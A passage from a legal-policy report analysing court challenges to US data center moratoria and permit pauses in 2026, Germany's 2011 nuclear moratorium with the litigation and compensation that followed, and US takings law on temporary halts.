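The Imperial County case has the clearest reasoning. California lets a county adopt an emergency zoning moratorium without the usual notice and hearings, but only if at least four-fifths of the board votes for it and the board finds a current and immediate threat. Judge Jeffrey Jones wrote in a tentative ruling that the county's findings "identify concerns and the possibility of conflict with regulations still being studied", according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium*. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported that by September 22 the court had struck down the moratorium on this ground and the county was drafting a replacement to meet the objection.

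This test makes it hard to use an emergency moratorium just to gain time for study. A county that does not yet know how a data center would affect its water supply has a good reason to wait, but it can't easily certify that the danger is immediate. It could adopt an ordinary zoning rule instead, though developers could file applications while it held hearings.

The developer, Sebastian Rucci, still could not build. In a challenge by the city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, another judge in the same county, Brooks Anderholt, held on September 9 that the county had unlawfully approved a merger of land parcels for the project without first reviewing the whole project's environmental effects (Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026)). The review requirement stopped the project more effectively than the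 moratorium because the county did not have to prove an emergency. Rucci argues that delay is expensive, citing a county study that put the project's economic output at about $98 million a year. But a delay mostly postpones that output, so the loss is smaller unless he cancels the project.

In Hill County, the developer RCM Hill LLC sued, saying the moratorium had made its right to buy 800 acres worthless. It claimed that the county had no power to impose the moratorium and had taken its property. However, the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a temporary building ban is not automatically a taking. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*, the county repealed the moratorium within a week of the suit and set up a new approval process for data centers.

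*Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, says the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. They probably do lack it, since Texas gives its counties little general zoning power. But the repeal is poor evidence of this, because a rural county facing a $100 million claim might give in even if its lawyers expected to win. Fear of litigation has had a similar effect elsewhere. KPBS reported that a council member in Calipatria, a town in Imperial County, voted against advancing a ban after warning that it would carry "a high risk of litigation".

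Other developers have had less success. In Nashville, the Atlanta firm DC BLOX challenged a moratorium on permits, but a federal judge found that the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Monterose (2026). Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* describes the suit as "largely dismissed". The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can refile with a clearer claim. The ruling does not establish that the moratorium was valid.

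Two Missouri cases involving the same developer, Trent Overhue, had opposite results. His side won an injunction against Benton County's moratorium in October, but a judge in Greene County refused one against the city of Springfield on November 9, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). The offshore wind developers could point to daily losses of over $1 million and ships with fixed departure dates. A company that has not started building usually has less evidence of harm, because it may be able to prove little financial loss from a delay of a few months.

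These are nearly all trial court rulings on different state laws, so they are of little use in predicting the next one. No court ruled on Logan County's moratorium. The state's attorney, who advises the county, declared it invalid, and by July officials expected to take up the applications for a $5 billion data center as soon as August (Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

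### New York's pause on state permits

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause data centers statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 directed the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing discretionary environmental permits for facilities that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order cited almost 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to the state's grid.

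The order imposes a moratorium through state permits and does not apply to local ones. A developer that needs only local permits may be able to build even a very large data center, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). But many large projects will probably need a state permit for backup generators, wetlands or water.

The pause lasts until the state finishes a general study of data centers' environmental effects. Hochul describes it as a one-year moratorium, but the order sets no deadline for the study. A developer kept waiting much longer than a year could argue, as Ensco did over its drilling permits, that an agency may not postpone a decision indefinitely.

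Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the governor had the authority to suspend permit processing, and whether the order is in effect a new regulation that should have gone through rulemaking. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down a stay-at-home order partly because it had not gone through rulemaking. Hochul's best reply is that New York already forbids agencies to approve a project before they finish its environmental review. But the order goes further, because it also makes each developer wait for a statewide study. No court appears to have ruled on either question by early December.

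A statute would remove most of the doubt about the governor's authority. In June the legislature passed a stricter moratorium, which covers facilities of 20 megawatts or more and would make data centers produce their own energy, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported that Hochul had not acted on that bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to do so. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. At least 15 other states are considering a pause or ban, and Oregon has already paused some permits.

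### Texas and the audit of the grid queue

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection before any could move forward. ERCOT, which by then had an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests, delayed a planned group review of them known as Batch Zero (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Over 1,800 projects had to wait, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

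Many of those requests were probably speculative, because developers often ask for power at several sites and build at only one. An audit was therefore a sensible way to find out how much new demand the grid would face, but the need for one was a weaker reason to stop the projects whose developers already had land, money and customers.

A grid pause does not stop a developer that generates its own power. On September 21 Abbott partly addressed this by telling the state's environmental agency, the TCEQ, to withhold permits until ERCOT had finished its review. The agency handles permits for air pollution and for stormwater on construction sites. In October two advocacy groups noticed that the agency was still approving some construction permits. Its automated filing system had kept approving them, so the agency suspended 17 permits, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

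On November 3, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centers paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month, his office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed issuing permits. ERCOT had heard from 93% of 465 projects but did not plan to report its full findings until December 10, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the TCEQ had resumed permitting without publishing the results or explaining how it would use them.

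Abbott's halt had a condition for ending it, but officials could decide for themselves when they had met it. Collecting answers does not complete a review, and requiring a published report would have made it harder to declare the condition satisfied early. The agency soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Other developers are hurrying to get permits before Hinojosa takes office in January, so the prospect of a second halt may speed up some of the construction she wants to prevent.

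### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings for large projects. Early press counts of the measures differed slightly.

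Few of these measures were total bans. Many cap a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or impose a short moratorium, in some cases 180 days. Others require public consent for large projects. At least six places voted for a ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). More than three-quarters of voters supported one in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A Kansas measure bars for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

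A popular vote avoids some of the objections that defeated Imperial County, since voters do not normally have to make findings. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), another Ohio case, the US Supreme Court held that a city may make zoning changes depend on a referendum. But voters cannot give a city a power that state law denies it. Legal 500 predicts that permanent bans would almost certainly fail because they exclude a lawful use of land altogether. Courts in Michigan and Pennsylvania take that objection seriously, but it is less certain to succeed in other states, especially if a developer can build in the next town.

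### Vested rights

A developer has a vested right to finish a project under the old rules once it has gone far enough under them. In most states, the developer needs a valid permit and must have spent substantial money or done substantial construction while relying on that permit in good faith. The California Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco had spent over $2 million on a large housing development but had no building permit for the homes, so it had to comply with a new coastal law.

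Some states protect developers sooner. In Washington State, a complete building permit application fixes the zoning rules that apply to it. Texas and North Carolina also let many applicants proceed under the rules in force when they applied. Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a North Carolina statute also generally prevents local moratoria from stopping a project that has a valid building permit, or one whose developer has spent heavily in reliance on an earlier approval.

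Suppose a county bans new data centers on June 1. One developer bought land for $40 million in May but has not applied to build. Another has spent $3 million and filed a complete building permit application in April. Only the second developer could proceed in Washington, and neither could in California. If the second had received its permit in April and poured the foundations, it could probably proceed in both states, while the first would still have to wait despite spending far more.

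Pending applicants also do better because officials tend to exempt them. New York's 2022 mining law spared plants with renewal applications on file, and British Columbia let mines close to connection proceed. Hochul's data center order exempts applications that the DEC had already declared complete, probably because New York law sets a deadline for the agency to decide on a complete application, and a developer can eventually get its permit by default if the agency does not respond. Exempting advanced projects weakens a halt but leads to fewer lawsuits by the companies with the most to lose.

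A judge may also be more sympathetic to a company that has already invested in a project. Chatham County officials adopted their moratorium after a developer proposed a 750-megawatt project to serve cryptocurrency mines, and Beck (2026) reported that the developer had spent $11 million on the plan. That history makes a general moratorium look like an order against one company. But courts don't always protect pending projects, as Rucci found when Judge Anderholt required the environmental review.

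A developer without vested rights may still seek compensation under state law. In Phoenix, a landowner who bought industrial land in 2021 is claiming more than $54 million because the city began in 2025 to require special permits for data centers. The city could defeat the claim by proving that its rule is necessary to protect public health, according to KJZZ's *Court: Phoenix must prove data center rules are a necessary protection or face $54M lawsuit* (2026).

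### What these halts can and cannot reach

Zoning and grid pauses mainly stop new capacity in one place, though a town that refuses a one-gigawatt data center may prevent the largest AI training site in its state. Because construction takes a year or more and a training run lasts weeks or months, a moratorium adopted today limits only the runs that developers hope to start later.

Most of these halts also exempt facilities that already have power, which can make those facilities more valuable. The National Law Review notes that limits on new construction reduce competition and may let existing data centers charge higher rents. An AI developer that already owns a large data center could benefit from a moratorium that delays its rivals.

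Air permit requirements can be used to challenge a facility that is already running. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, an AI developer now owned by SpaceX, over gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines, totaling at least 495 megawatts, without the required permits. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). At the time of that decision, she had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

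If Brown ordered the turbines shut, xAI might have to slow or stop training at Colossus 2, but it could resume as soon as it got permits or found cleaner power, no matter how dangerous the model was. A government that used an air permit to stop a training run for safety reasons would also risk the problem that hurt the government in the offshore wind cases, where the activity that officials stopped was not the source of the danger they cited.

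Companies can also move. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, the American share of Bitcoin's computing rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated. Moving a whole AI data center would be slower, because AI chips need more elaborate buildings and networks than Bitcoin machines. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it on rented computers in another state or country. New York's 12 gigawatts of requests are about one-fortieth of the Texas total. Even if most of the Texas requests are speculative, a halt in New York alone leaves developers many other places to build.

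Size limits leave another gap because a developer could divide a training run among several sites that each fall below 50 megawatts, if the connections between them were fast enough. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centers.

Officials who control land and power also know little about what a facility computes. A permit application describes floor area, generators and megawatts. Computers in the same building may train a model, answer chatbot questions and store hospital records, and cutting off the electricity would stop all of it. An official who wanted to halt only the training run would need the operator's cooperation or other authority over the computing.

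## Hearing the operator and paying for the loss: Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium

Germany closed its oldest nuclear reactors in two steps in 2011. In March, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, state ministries ordered the operators to shut them for three months. That summer, parliament passed a law that kept those reactors shut and set a closing date for each of the others. The courts treated the two measures very differently, though accounts of the phase-out often conflate them. Judges ruled that the March orders against the Biblis plant were unlawful, but the operators appear to have recovered nothing for those three months. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the summer law, and the government later paid the operators about €2.4 billion.

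### Three months by ministerial order

In December 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. After the tsunami struck Fukushima on March 11, 2011, it announced a "moratorium". A legal opinion by the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2011), noted that the announcements left unclear whether the government meant to suspend the extension itself or to shut down individual reactors under its supervisory powers. The difference mattered because the extension was a statute, which ministers cannot suspend by announcement.

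The government chose to halt the reactors through its supervisory powers. German states supervise reactors on its behalf, so the federal environment ministry told them to issue the orders and gave them the reasons to include, according to kleineAnfragen's *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke*, a parliamentary question about the government's role. Between March 16 and 18, the states ordered the operators of six reactors to stop them for three months or not restart them. One of the six, Biblis B, had been off since February for an overhaul. Two other old reactors, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had been down for repairs since 2007, according to a second opinion from the Bundestag research service (2011).

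The orders were based on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. It lets the supervising authority order an operator to stop a plant temporarily, among other things, when the operator breaks the law or the terms of its licence, or when conditions at the plant could endanger life, health or property through radiation. Nobody accused the operators of a breach, so the orders relied on the possible danger from radiation.

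The government argued that a suspicion of danger was enough to justify the orders, and that Fukushima had raised one. Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, concluded that the orders were probably unlawful. It argued that even a suspicion has to rest on a thorough assessment, and that the ministries had not made one for any of the seven reactors it counted in the moratorium. Its opinion is more persuasive because the institute had no reason to favor the power companies.

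In 1979, American regulators closed five reactors because a computer program used in the plants' safety calculations was faulty, though there was no sign of an imminent accident. The German ministries had no such defect to cite, only the accident in Japan. The Hesse state parliament (Hessischer Landtag) later held an inquiry into the Biblis shutdown, and its report discusses the fact that events in Japan did not apply directly to Biblis.

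### Why RWE won

RWE, the owner of Biblis, sued in time. But the summer law closed the plant for good before the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse ruled, so there was no longer an order to cancel. An American court might have dismissed the case as moot, as the Fifth Circuit did with the appeal over the drilling moratorium. German procedure let RWE instead seek a declaration that the orders had been unlawful. According to the *Editorial* (2013) of the energy law journal ZNER, the court agreed that RWE had a sufficient interest in the declaration because it planned to claim damages.

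On February 27, 2013, the court ruled for RWE on both reactors. Power Magazine reported that one ground was the ministry's failure to hear the company properly before issuing the orders. German law normally lets a firm comment before an authority issues an order against it. The authority may skip this step if delay would be dangerous, but Hesse had a weak case for doing so. Biblis B was not running, so taking a few days to hear RWE about that reactor would have exposed nobody to an accident.

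The court also found that the orders did not meet section 19(3)'s requirement of a danger and that the ministry had misused its discretion. A German authority that "may" act has to weigh for itself whether to act and how far to go. Hesse had used reasons written in Berlin, with little sign that it had weighed either question. In *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig* (Dorn, 2013), Angela Dorn, a Green member of the state parliament, pressed the government to explain both the missing hearing and the faulty discretion. Her party wanted the reactors closed, so her complaint was about how the ministry had acted.

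A hearing would probably not have changed the decision, which the Chancellor had already announced, but it would have forced the ministry to consider what was wrong at Biblis. If the ministry had identified a problem, the order would have had a better legal basis. If not, officials would have known within days that they needed a statute.

On December 20, 2013, the Federal Administrative Court refused Hesse permission to appeal either judgment, which made the Hessian rulings final (Gärditz, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, a note on the decision). Opposition members of the state parliament warned that RWE might now claim damages (Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues, *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*). RWE did claim about €235 million, but that case ended without a judgment on the amount.

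### E.ON's lost €382 million

E.ON obeyed the orders for its Isar 1 and Unterweser reactors and did not challenge them. On October 1, 2014, after RWE's victory, E.ON sued the federal government and the states of Bavaria and Lower Saxony for damages. E.ON's law firm, Gleiss Lutz, put the company's losses at around €380 million.

The regional court in Hanover rejected E.ON's claim in July 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim* (2016). E.ON could have challenged the orders in court immediately but chose not to, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*. Under the German Civil Code, someone who suffers a loss from an unlawful official act gets no damages if they intentionally or carelessly failed to avert the loss by using a legal remedy. The court could therefore reject the claim without finding that the orders were lawful.

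E.ON objected that a lawsuit would have outlasted the three-month moratorium, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *E.ON fail to win compensation for German plant closures*, so winning would have come too late to prevent the loss. Many halted firms would share this objection. It would be serious in the United States, where a firm has to persuade a judge to suspend an order, but it is weaker in Germany, where a lawsuit against an official order normally suspends the order automatically. An authority can prevent that by declaring the order immediately enforceable, but the firm can then ask a court for a quick ruling that restores the suspension. E.ON therefore needed to file a complaint, not win a final judgment within three months.

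The company had little time to sue. Durner (2012) explains in a model exam case that a firm normally has one month to sue over an order from a state minister. For Unterweser, which stopped on March 18, the deadline would have been in mid-April, two months before the order ran out. The company could hardly call the problem unforeseen, because the Bundestag's research service had written that operators would have to sue over the orders if they wanted damages (Bundestag 2011).

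RWE's conduct, however, gives E.ON's position some support. Hesse had apparently not declared its order immediately enforceable, so RWE's lawsuit suspended the order and left the company free to restart Biblis A, but RWE kept the reactor off. Few companies would restart an old reactor against the Chancellor's wishes a few weeks after Fukushima. If E.ON would also have kept its reactors off after suing, its failure to sue did not cause its loss. The German rule takes no account of this pressure. Under it, a firm that obtains a suspension but does not use it has made a business decision, and the state owes it no compensation.

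EnBW had already lost its €261 million claim for Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1 in the same way (Lang and Lang, *EnBW*, 2016). In April 2016 the regional court in Bonn held that the company should have sought a court order against the shutdown at once (DW, *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*, 2016). EnBW had an unusual reason not to challenge the orders, because the state of Baden-Württemberg had issued them and also owned almost half of the company.

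The rule makes sense because it gives the government a chance to withdraw or fix a bad order before the losses grow, and it discourages firms from accepting a halt just because they expect to be compensated. But it also forces a firm to either sue its regulator during the emergency, when the public is least sympathetic, or give up its claim to the money.

### A law with closing dates

Parliament's amendment took effect on August 6, 2011. It immediately closed eight of Germany's 17 reactors, including those already idle, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. It also cancelled the December 2010 extension.

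An earlier phase-out law, from 2002, gave each reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce. Parliament calculated the quotas from a standard life of 32 years, which was meant to let the owners recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. Owners could transfer quota between reactors, generally from older to newer ones, and the law set no final shutdown date. The 2010 law added more than 1,804 terawatt-hours of new quota, nearly twice what was left of the old.

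RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The fourth big operator, EnBW, did not, and probably could not have, because it was in public hands and the court does not let German public bodies, or companies they control, claim constitutional rights against the state. Vattenfall belonged to the Swedish state, but the court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) made an exception for it because a company owned by a foreign government has no power over people in Germany and would otherwise have had no way to challenge a German statute in a German court.

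The court rejected the companies' first argument, that parliament had expropriated them, which would have entitled them to compensation automatically. Under the German constitution, an expropriation takes property from its owner and gives it to the state or someone else for a public purpose. The companies had lost the right to use their reactors, but they still owned the plants, and nobody else had acquired any of their property. The court held that a restriction on use is not an expropriation, even if it makes the property almost worthless. It also held that an operating licence is not property in itself, because it is a permission to do something dangerous that the law otherwise forbids.

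The companies also complained that parliament had acted too hastily and without establishing the facts. A similar complaint had succeeded against Hesse, but this one challenged a statute and failed. The court held that the constitution imposes no separate duty on parliament to investigate facts or give reasons for a law. The law's effects must be constitutional, regardless of what parliament knew or wrote down when it passed the law.

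The remaining question was whether the law was proportionate, and mainly whether it burdened the companies excessively. The judges applied the test strictly because the law took away specific rights of use, and they reached different results for the 2010 and 2002 quotas.

### Changing one's mind about a known risk

The companies called parliament's response to Fukushima contradictory and irrational. They pointed out that parliament had judged German reactors safe enough for another 12 years at the end of 2010, then reversed itself within months although it had learned nothing new about them. The court accepted these facts. By 2016 almost everyone agreed that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German plants, and the members of parliament who proposed the law had written only of a "reassessment" of the risks.

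The court still upheld the cancellation. It reasoned that a reactor accident is extremely unlikely but could be extremely destructive. Engineers can estimate the probability and the damage, but they cannot determine whether a society should accept such a risk. The court treated this as a political decision that depends heavily on whether the public accepts the technology. Parliament may therefore react to an accident abroad that changes public attitudes toward a risk, even if the accident gives people no new information about it.

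Much of the argument depends on the fact that the risk was real. Closing the reactors 12 years earlier would remove 12 years of exposure to it and leave less nuclear waste to dispose of. The court let parliament decide that a small, known chance of disaster was no longer worth taking. Justice Rehnquist had made a similar argument in *State Farm*.

The judges also limited the principle by requiring that a serious restriction on property rest on dangers that one can realistically see behind the public's fears. They added that a political wish to follow changing public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys the value of legally protected investments. They declined to say in general how much weight public fear deserves. A government that halted a less dangerous industry after a scare could not rely on this judgment with much confidence.

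The companies had also done little to earn the 2010 quota, which parliament had granted for reasons of energy and climate policy, not in return for anything they had given up or spent. The quota had been law for only three months when the government declared the moratorium, too short a time for the companies to build a business around it. The court concluded that parliament could withdraw it without compensating them.

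### The quota that parliament had promised

The 2002 quotas were different because parliament had granted them as a kind of compensation when the companies lost their licences, which had no end date. The government of the day had also promised to let the plants run undisturbed until they had used up their quotas. The court held that a legislature can break a transitional promise of this kind only if it shows that keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and that a changed view of the risk is not enough.

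The new closing dates left Vattenfall and RWE too little time to use their quotas, even by shifting them to their other reactors. Vattenfall stood to lose about 46,000 gigawatt-hours, more than four years of output from a typical reactor and about two-thirds of the quota it had left at the end of 2010. RWE stood to lose roughly 36,000 to 42,000 gigawatt-hours. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had more time than they needed to use their quotas.

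The government blamed Vattenfall for part of its loss because its Krümmel reactor had spent years out of service. The court replied that the 2002 law had set no deadline, so the company had been free to repair the reactor at its own pace. Krümmel was also the only reactor that fell well short of the 32-year standard. Parliament had ended its operation after 27 years, and the government cited no specific safety concern to justify this.

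Keeping the promise would have placed little burden on the public. The two companies' lost production equaled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with about 262 years for all the 2002 quotas. Parliament could have avoided the problem by rearranging the closing dates without moving the final one.

The court also faulted the law for making no provision for operators who had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension and then seen those investments become worthless. RWE, for instance, argued that without the extension it would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 and not refitted it. Parliament was free to cancel the extra quota, but because it had encouraged this spending, it had to provide some compensation.

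The judges ruled that only investments made between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium, could qualify for compensation. After that notice, no operator could reasonably count on the extension. The moratorium therefore reduced what the state might owe, even though the orders imposing it at Biblis were unlawful.

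The court left the law in force and gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to repair it. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, ensure the companies could sell their unused quota on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Any compensation had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of what the companies had lost.

### A failed repair and a treaty claim

On the day of the judgment, environment minister Barbara Hendricks announced in a ministry statement that the companies' claims for billions were off the table (Bundesumweltministerium, *Hendricks*, 2016). Press reports had put those claims at about €19 billion in total. She was right about most of that sum, but settling the rest took more than four years.

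In its first attempt to repair the law, Bundesumweltministerium (2018) proposed that the companies could claim money after the end of 2022, and only for quota they had failed to transfer to another reactor "despite serious efforts". Parliament passed a law along these lines in summer 2018. Vattenfall objected that it would have to offer its quota to competitors without knowing what terms it must accept. The 2016 judgment had already identified this difficulty. Only E.ON and EnBW had room for extra quota, so they could largely dictate the price.

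Vattenfall went back to the Constitutional Court and won on September 29, 2020. The 2018 law had never taken effect because it needed approval from the European Commission, or a binding statement that no approval was necessary, and the Commission had given neither. The court also found the law's content inadequate. The duty to seek a transfer was unreasonable, and one operator could have had its compensation reduced twice, according to a summary by the Bundestag research service. Parliament could not bring the same text into force and had to write a new law "alsbald" (soon).

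By then Vattenfall had been pursuing a second claim for eight years. In May 2012 it began arbitration against Germany over the 2011 law at ICSID, the World Bank's investment tribunal, as the government reported in the Bundestag's *Gerichtsverfahren im Atomkraftbereich* (2014). It claimed about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. RWE and E.ON could not bring such a claim because, as German companies, they were not foreign investors in Germany.

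An investment treaty gives a halted firm some advantages. The tribunal applies the treaty, so it would not have been bound by Germany's narrow definition of expropriation. Many tribunals treat a measure that destroys nearly all of an investment's value as an expropriation. Investors can also claim that a state broke its duty of fair and equitable treatment, for example by reversing a policy after encouraging them to invest. The usual remedy is money, so a win would not have restarted any reactors.

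Germany argued that EU law barred the case, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Achmea* (2018) that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two member states was invalid. The tribunal rejected the objection in August 2018. It never ruled on whether Germany owed Vattenfall anything.

### The settlement of 2021

In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies about €2.43 billion. In return the companies dropped their remaining lawsuits over the phase-out, and Vattenfall ended the arbitration. Parliament wrote the payments into the Atomic Energy Act that summer. The table compares them with the court's estimate of how the closing dates had affected each company.

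| Company | Effect of the 2011 closing dates on its 2002 quota | Payment | What the payment covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | About 46,000 GWh it could not use | €1,425 million | Unused quota |
| RWE | About 36,000 to 42,000 GWh it could not use | €880 million | Unused quota and devalued investments |
| EnBW | At least 9,000 GWh of spare capacity | €80 million | Devalued investments |
| E.ON | More than 35,000 GWh of spare capacity | €42.5 million | Devalued investments |

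Almost all the money went to the two companies with unused quota, consistent with the 2016 judgment. EnBW received €80 million although it had not joined the constitutional case. None of the payments was for the three-month moratorium.

Vattenfall's share comes to about €31 for each megawatt-hour in the court's estimate, roughly the average wholesale price of German electricity in 2020. A company that never generates the power also saves the cost of fuel and staff, so by that measure Vattenfall got a good price. The choice of year is debatable, however, because electricity had sold for considerably more in 2011 and prices rose steeply soon after the settlement.

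It is hard to tell whether the treaty claim raised the payment. Vattenfall received less than a third of what it had sought from the tribunal, and the Constitutional Court had already ordered compensation for the quota. But the arbitration gave the government another reason to settle. That reason weakened soon after the settlement, in September 2021, when the Court of Justice held in *Komstroy* that investors from one EU country cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty to take another EU country to arbitration.

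### Other halts before treaty tribunals

The outcome of treaty claims against halts can be uncertain. Italy banned new oil and gas production within 12 nautical miles of its coast and refused a British company, Rockhopper, permission to develop a field there. In 2022 a tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, so the case settles little about the ban itself.

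In 2011 the Canadian province of Quebec revoked all oil and gas exploration permits beneath the St. Lawrence River and paid nothing for them. Lone Pine, an American company that had hoped to extract shale gas there, sued under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed its claims in 2022 and accepted that the province had acted for a legitimate environmental purpose.

A treaty claim also depends on who owns the halted firm and which treaties the owner's home country has signed. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023. The treaty protects investments made before a country leaves for another 20 years, so a Swiss or Japanese owner of an existing German power plant could still bring a claim. A Swedish owner in Vattenfall's position would now face the *Komstroy* ruling.

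## Claims for compensation in the United States

Germany paid its nuclear operators about €2.4 billion, mostly because parliament had broken a promise to let them use up their quotas. By contrast, a firm that the US federal government halts usually recovers nothing, even if a court finds the order unlawful. Its main options are to claim that the government took its property or broke a contract.

### When a lawful halt is a taking

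The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". An owner who brings a takings claim accepts that the government acted lawfully but argues that the public should bear the cost.

The government almost always has to pay if it occupies property or lets other people onto it. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California committed a physical taking by letting union organizers onto farms for three hours a day, 120 days a year. A halt order seldom fits this rule, because the owner of an idle plant can still keep other people out.

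The government must also pay if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), after a state law barred David Lucas from building homes on two beachfront lots that had cost him $975,000. The rule does not cover uses that the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited. A government that shut down a plant for poisoning its neighbors could argue that the owner never had a right to run it that way.

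Most other claims fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts weigh three factors:

- how much the restriction costs the owner;
- how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles an occupation or a general rule for the public good.

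The railroad company lost, partly because it could still use the terminal as it always had. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supports property owners, surveyed more than 200 state court rulings on regulatory takings. He found that owners almost always lose under this test, according to the landlord trade publication Multifamily Dive.

Even a very large loss may not entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles banned brickmaking in a residential district, and a brickyard owner said his land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000. The Supreme Court upheld the ban without requiring the city to pay him.

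### Why a temporary halt is harder to challenge

Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried to extend the *Lucas* rule to temporary halts. A regional planning agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that the agency automatically owed them payment because they had lost all use of their land for those months.

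In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban on development does not automatically require compensation. Justice Stevens reasoned that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the land regains its value when the ban ends, so courts should consider the whole period of ownership. He also worried that an automatic duty to pay would make ordinary permit delays too expensive or push planners into hasty decisions. The length of a delay still counts under the *Penn Central* test, and he suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

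Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, said the ban had lasted almost six years, because the owners still couldn't build after the 32 months ended. He objected that a government could avoid paying for a long ban by calling it temporary.

Stevens's reasoning is more convincing for land than for equipment that ages. Land at Lake Tahoe may be worth as much after a 32-month halt as before it, but a computer that stands idle that long has lost much of its useful life.

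### Business closures during COVID-19

*Tahoe-Sierra* made it difficult for closed businesses to win takings compensation, and most received none. Pennsylvania's supreme court relied on it in *DeVito* in April 2020, when it rejected a takings claim because the owners had lost the use of their premises only temporarily and the governor had acted to protect lives.

The other *Penn Central* factors did not help owners much either. Most kept their premises, and many could still use them in limited ways, such as selling takeaway meals. A restaurant owner who rented could lose the whole business even though the building kept its value, but takings law gives business income little protection. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land for a military site from owners who grew and canned corn there. They received payment for the land but not for the lost business.

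Many closed firms received public money through relief programs such as the Paycheck Protection Program. Those payments did not depend on whether a closure order had taken anyone's property.

### *Darby* and the eviction moratorium

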